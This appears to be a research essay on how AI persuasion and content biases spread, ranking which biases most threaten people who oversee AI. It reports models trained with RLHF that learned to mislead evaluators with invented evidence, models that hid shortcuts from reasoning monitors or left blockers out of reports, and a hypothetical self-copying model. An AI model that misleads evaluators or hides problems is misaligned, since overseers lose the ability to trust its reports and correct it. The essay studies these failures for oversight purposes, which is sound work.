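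A reward model could exaggerate a slight human preference for negative messages in a similar way, especially if a developer always selects the highest-scoring draft. This is only an analogy, because the program in the experiment wasn't a language model.

People's trust in AI contributed too. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 11% of the time when another person did. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, people changed their answer 32% of the time, so the label alone made a large difference.

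A related experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the likeliest financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. There was no such increase among people who saw abstract patterns instead. Pictures can therefore strengthen a stereotype without an explicit claim.

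In another task, people's own judgments became more accurate after they worked with an accurate algorithm, so the same process can spread better judgment. The researchers didn't train a new program on the final group's answers or have that group pass anything on to others, so it is unknown whether the bias would keep growing.

### The case for skepticism

Some researchers doubt that AI persuasion will spread very far. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. Many people who endorse a wild rumor don't act as if it were true. For example, people who left a bad review for a restaurant rumored to be holding children captive would presumably have done more if they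 had really believed the rumor.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied this view to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), which responds to three common fears:

- AI will produce more misinformation. But there was already plenty, and most people see little of it. The people who consume a lot of it are a small minority who seek it out, so demand is the main limit.
- AI will make misinformation more convincing. But its producers could already make convincing material and often don't need to, since a real photo with a false caption can be enough.
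- AI will tailor misinformation to each person. But evidence that tailored messages persuade much better was limited, and the producer still has to get people's attention.

The last point also applies to the conversation experiments, in which researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot about politics for several minutes. Few people would otherwise do this with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may not be able to reach the people it is meant to persuade, and that people who wouldn't volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. Much of the effect also fades within months, which limits the time a persuaded person has to persuade others.

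Retelling should strengthen the skeptics' case. The second listener hears a shorter argument from someone who can't answer most follow-up questions, and may also hear objections from other people. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, a correction right after the misleading conversation lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The argument about demand is weaker when people ask a chatbot for information. In a survey of 2,499 people in the United Kingdom, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. A chatbot with a content bias could therefore reach voters without competing for their attention. But they also found that conversations with chatbots increased political knowledge about as much as searching the web did,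 so chatbots may often give these voters accurate information.

People's ability to judge whether claims are plausible seems to offer them limited protection during a conversation. Most of Grok's and Gemini's claims in favor of conspiracy theories were false, yet both models made people believe the theories considerably more. The participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so they already found them fairly plausible. People with firmer views might be harder to persuade.

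Checking the source may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive, and the AI label made Glickman and Sharot's participants more willing to change their answers. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, although frequent users were harder to persuade. Someone who hears the claim retold can't see its source unless the speaker mentions it, and will judge the claim partly by how much they trust the speaker.

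On current evidence, the skeptics are probably right that most false claims from chatbots won't spread far through conversation. Their argument is weaker for a bias that many people get directly from the same model. A chatbot can also affect people who never hear what it said. If flattering advice makes a user less willing to repair a conflict, as it did in experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, it also affects the other person in the conflict.

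## Which biases matter most for people who oversee AI systems

People who oversee AI systems often have to rely on what those systems tell them. Evaluators judge a model's work or its reports when they rate answers for training, test models before release, or check what an AI agent did overnight. The public and officials decide what developers may build and sell. Most of them never see a test result and instead hear about AI from the news, speeches, friends and chatbots.

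The following questions help rank the biases for each group. The more yes answers a bias gets, the more it should worry an overseer.

1. Does optimization reward it?
2. Does it change what the overseer believes?
3. Does it survive retelling, for instance when an evaluator summarizes a report for a manager?
4. Would a fact-check miss it?

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary post-training makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. The post-training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people approve of. One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote computer programs.

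The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of the same kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The researchers rewarded the program-writing model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

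Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
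|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training rarely made the models right more often, yet people approved of their work more. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

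Approval therefore became weaker evidence that an answer was right. If half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators accept 80% of those and accept wrong answers at the rates in the first row, an accepted answer would be right 66% of the time before training and 55% after it.

The evaluators' comments suggest why this happened. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so students had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed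 the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

The misleading answers contained the kind of specific evidence that also made chatbots persuasive about politics. Training had removed the contradictions and crashes that would have helped an evaluator notice the errors, but the errors remained. None of this looks like the classic content biases, because the answers weren't especially negative, social or moralized.

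When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the main problem was the flawed reward, not optimization itself. However, the models were small and are now old, the time limits were tight, and the result for programs comes from only ten students. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, and the remaining ones may be harder to find, but this experiment can't show whether they are.

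The most relevant newer evidence comes from a 2026 persuasion contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, who warn that an AI system with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it. Knowing about the subject gave people limited protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points with listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points with those who knew more. The AI also converted 48% of the people who had started out opposed, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. But these were political issues with no answers to check against, and an evaluator who can run a program or look up a fact is in a stronger position.

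### Missing doubt

An answer can also mislead an evaluator by sounding too sure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Some crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text, others marked its errors, and a third group rated how assertive and complex it was. The researchers also carefully checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error.

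The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They thought the cautious texts contained more errors than texts written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer when they checked, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Training a model on the crowdworkers' judgments would therefore penalize the more accurate texts for their tone.

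Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. It may not have raised the ratings, since people may also hear confidence in an answer they already consider good, but the correlation alone can be enough for training to make a model more assertive. As some preliminary evidence of this, the paper reports that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality.

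Factual errors also lowered the overall ratings surprisingly little, and much less than refusals to answer, which lowered them the most. Raters can see a refusal immediately, but they have to look up facts to find an error.

The cautious texts were an extreme case, because the instructions told the model to respond defensively, as if it didn't know the subject. Evaluators might not object to a sentence like "I tested this on two of the three files." Ghafouri and Ferrara found that people rated a hedged text about sweeteners as slightly more credible than an assertive one, so evaluators probably don't dislike all doubt. But they seem to be poor at telling whether an answer's confidence is justified, and the relay experiments suggest that hedges are easily lost before an evaluator reads the text.

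### Missing bad news

Two cases from late 2026 involve models that left out unwelcome facts about their own work.

The first concerns a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a task. Evaluators read these notes to check whether the model is taking improper shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

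*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more of Google's account of the run, which was small and not part of any model Google released. Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. An evaluator who counted only those words would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

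The second case comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as the older model on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

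An unreported obstacle is hard to notice because every sentence in the report can still be true. Suppose an agent has to compare sales in five regions, but the file for one region is missing. It might write, "Sales rose in all the regions in the data." A fact-checker with the data would confirm this, but a manager would probably conclude that sales had risen in all five.

A false alarm, by contrast, tells the evaluator where to look. Suppose an agent finishes 100 tasks and runs into real obstacles in 10 of them. If it reports obstacles in 30 tasks, including those 10, the evaluator can find all the real ones by checking 30 tasks, though 20 of the checks will be wasted. If it reports only four of the real obstacles, the evaluator would have to go through the other 96 tasks to find the remaining six. Too many false alarms would eventually make the evaluator stop checking, but the evaluator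 can at least see that problem.

For evaluators, missing bad news and missing doubt may therefore matter more than excess negativity. This is an inference, because no experiment has compared their effects on the same evaluators. It has some support from the simulated booking assistant that learned to hide failed bookings and the model that made anxious messages hopeful when told to address a person.

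### Other explanations for the two cases

One objection is that neither case demonstrates a bias toward pleasant content. In the run at Google, training directly penalized mentions of shortcuts. No reader preferred good news, and a penalty on cheerful words would presumably have removed cheerful words instead. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, which supports this explanation.

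The omissions in OpenAI's case could have several causes. The new models solve demanding tasks with fewer words, and a model that writes less may fail to mention a missing file, along with other details. The models may also have learned to score well with automatic graders. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions, which suggests that the models often have information about the obstacle and could have mentioned it.

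The objection is right that these cases don't show whether human preferences teach models to leave out bad news. A developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem, but an evaluator who reads an incomplete report is missing the same information whatever the cause. The Google case also shows that a model can stop reporting a problem if training penalizes mentioning it, even if no one rewards good news.

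### A ranking for evaluators

| Rank | Content | Does optimization reward it? | Does it change belief? | Does it survive retelling? | Would a fact-check miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing bad news | Yes, when mentioning a problem lowers the score | Probably, but hardly tested | Yes, because later readers can't restore it | Yes |
| 2 | Missing doubt | Probably | Yes, confident text seems to have fewer errors | Usually, and relays often add certainty to careful writing | Often |
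| 3 | Invented or one-sided evidence | Yes | Yes | The conclusion does, the details mostly don't | Only if the evidence is true but one-sided |
| 4 | Negative and threatening content | Depends on the score | Somewhat | Often | Rarely |
| 5 | Moralized content | Yes, but mainly scores based on audiences | Little sign of it | Not especially | Sometimes |
| 6 | Social and counterintuitive content | Unknown | No, and counterintuitive claims seem less believable | Often | Rarely |

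The order of the top three is debatable. Wen and colleagues directly measured whether people believe invented support, so the evidence for that is much better than the evidence on omissions. Omissions come first because an evaluator is least likely to catch them.

Moralized content ranks low because an evaluator checking a spreadsheet will rarely see any. It could matter more if a model's output included arguments about how people should treat the model. For example, an evaluator persuaded that a test was cruel might end it early.

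### Alarm and blame in the debate about AI

The classic biases matter more for the public and officials, because they hear about AI through many retellings and the messages compete for attention. The transmission chains used stories about things like hospitals, shoes and love affairs, not the dangers of AI, so applying their results to this debate is also an inference.

Missing doubt probably matters most for this group too. Most claims about what AI will do are forecasts, so how uncertain they are is a large part of what they mean. A summary can easily turn "Some researchers think this could happen within ten years" into "Researchers expect this within ten years." A fact-checker can confirm that these researchers exist but can't check the forecast yet.

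Moralized content comes second. It does well on scores based on votes, engagement and approval, although there is little sign that it changes beliefs. Officials also respond to what people do, and the petition experiment found that appeals to empathy and moral outrage produced more signatures than facts did. In a debate about AI, moralizing can change the subject. Compare two invented sentences about the same test:

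- "In 40 trials, the model tried to copy itself twice."
- "The company knew its model was trying to escape and sold it anyway."

A regulator can use the first. The second is more likely to spread, and might even be fair, but it shifts the question from how often the model does this to who is wicked. Opponents of regulation can do the same by calling everyone who worries about AI a fanatic.

The bias toward threats ranks third. People believe and retell threats fairly readily, but rewarding AI systems for engagement favors fearful messages less than angry ones, and rewarding them for approval can suppress warnings altogether. Optimized AI messages might therefore increase the public's fear less than its anger.

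Counterintuitive content may affect how people respond to reports that an AI system deceived its makers. Such a system is an object with a mind, which is a standard example of a minimally counterintuitive idea. People might remember the report well and still find it hard to believe, though neither reaction is evidence of whether the deception happened.

### When the alarm may be justified

Treating alarm about AI as a bias to correct would be a mistake. People may repeat a true warning for the same reasons they repeat a false one, in which case a warning's popularity is weak evidence of whether it is true.

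Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. A warning about it would reach you with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't, because frightening stories spread anyway. Hearing the warning should raise your estimate to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%.

If false warnings reached you only 10% of the time, the same warning would raise your estimate to 69%. So a bias toward threats should make people update less on each warning, but it gives them no reason to think the danger is smaller than they thought before.

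The same reasoning applies to reassurance, and an official who discounts only warnings would end up too relaxed. AI companies profit from reassurance, chatbots trained on approval may give it to users who want it, and in the network experiments with simulated disasters, false reassurance at first spread faster than true warnings.

Even an unlikely danger can justify precautions, as in the smoke-detector argument. But much of the debate about AI concerns how likely and how bad the danger is, and what would be lost by taking precautions. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will see far more harm in delaying it than someone who expects it to produce better advertisements. A content bias can distort all these estimates at once by making disasters easier to imagine than the patients a delay would harm, or the reverse.

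Chatbots also influence this debate directly, because people ask them whether AI is dangerous. A sycophantic model could tell a worried user that the worry is justified and a relaxed user that there is nothing to fear. Its answers might look balanced on average, even if both users became more certain of their views.

### Testing models in chains before release

Before releasing a model, a developer could run transmission chains on it, using the same setup as Ghafouri and Ferrara. For oversight, the chains might start with a report with equal numbers of successes, failures and open questions. If the successes survive better than the failures and open questions, the model has a bias that matters to evaluators.

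Such a test doesn't need 100 steps, since nearly all the losses in the library article came in the first 20. It should use many different texts, because repeating one text mostly shows how the model treats that text. Someone also has to check each item individually. In the library experiment, a general measure of similarity in meaning fell only moderately while two-thirds of the items disappeared, so a developer relying on that measure might have thought the relay was working well.

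These tests can find a bias, but there seems to be no published case of a developer using one to correct a model. To show that the model amplifies the bias, the developer would also have to pay people to retell the same reports.

### Scoring accuracy and completeness

Rewarding correctness has the most direct evidence of any remedy, because Wen and colleagues tested it on the same tasks. It is easy to apply only where someone can check the answers, as with programs and reading questions. For a report on a long project, developers may have only another person's opinion to check against.

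A score for accuracy also has to cover omissions. Two measures from information retrieval, the study of search engines, make the difference clear:

precision = true statements / all statements in the report

recall = known problems mentioned / all known problems.

A report with ten statements, all true, that mentions two of five problems has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. Fact-checks of persuasive chatbots measure only precision. To measure recall, a tester has to know the problems in advance, so testers usually create them, for example by deleting a file before the agent starts. OpenAI already runs similar tests, including one called "Broken Search Tool", which the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists under avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

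A model could also get a high recall score by reporting every imaginable problem, so developers would need to reward both measures. They also have to be careful about what they penalize, because the run at Google suggests that punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can hide the shortcuts instead of stopping them. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize models for their written reasoning.

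### Keeping the source with the summary

An overseer who receives an AI summary should also be able to see the text it came from. The best argument is that a model can't restore what an earlier model dropped, as the library experiment showed in its final step for a human reader.

But access to the source is not enough. In the question-answering experiment, the evaluators had the original passage and still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. They had three minutes for several thousand words, and a well-chosen quotation from the passage could make a wrong answer look better. Linking each claim to its source sentence and listing what the summary left out would probably help more. The experiments described here didn't test this, and a model that hides problems might also leave them off the list.

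Monitoring a model's internal activity may not solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that predicts from a model's internal states whether its output is flawed. An earlier version had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than chance on models that had learned from ordinary training to mislead people.

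### Training against manipulative rhetoric

Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o a standing instruction to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked it to write propaganda. Their detector still classified 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda.

They then changed a version of Llama 3.1 through further training. For each of 1,000 claims taken from news articles, they paired a propagandistic article with a plain one. They compared three methods:

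- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the plain articles.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to make the plain article in each pair more likely relative to the propagandistic one.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) does both in one step, by adding a penalty to ordinary imitation when the propagandistic article is too likely.

All three training methods significantly reduced propaganda on new claims, and ORPO worked best. This is fairly good evidence that training can suppress a style that a simple instruction can't. But the test was somewhat circular, because the detector that measured the improvement also helped sort the news articles used in training. A model could learn to avoid the detector's warning signs and still mislead people in other ways.

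The method also addresses the wrong problem for evaluators. Of the techniques the researchers looked for, only minimization, which makes something seem less important than it is, resembles leaving out bad news. A calmly worded report that doesn't mention a missing file would pass. The method is more promising for public debate because it targets fear and blame directly, but a developer would have to make sure that the model can still give justified warnings.

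### Current rules on manipulation

Company frameworks differ on whether manipulation is a severe risk. Google describes its Frontier Safety Framework as a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models, built around thresholds called critical capability levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against one such level for "harmful manipulation" and includes outside testing. It treats manipulation as misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and covers cheating by the model itself in a separate alignment assessment.

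OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It also covered persuasion until April 2025, when OpenAI said it would instead deal with that risk through other rules, such as its restrictions on using its products for political campaigns.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so the manipulation can be illegal even if nobody intended to distort people's decisions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever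 is higher.

Developers of general-purpose models can sign a separate code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. It mentions manipulation that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, which would include the officials who regulate AI.

These rules protect the public better than evaluators. A campaign that used a chatbot to deceive voters could fall under the ban if it caused enough harm. An agent that leaves a missing file out of its report almost certainly wouldn't, because it uses no manipulative technique and a single omission rarely does significant harm. Developers who rely on thousands of such reports to decide whether a model is safe would have to find the omissions themselves.
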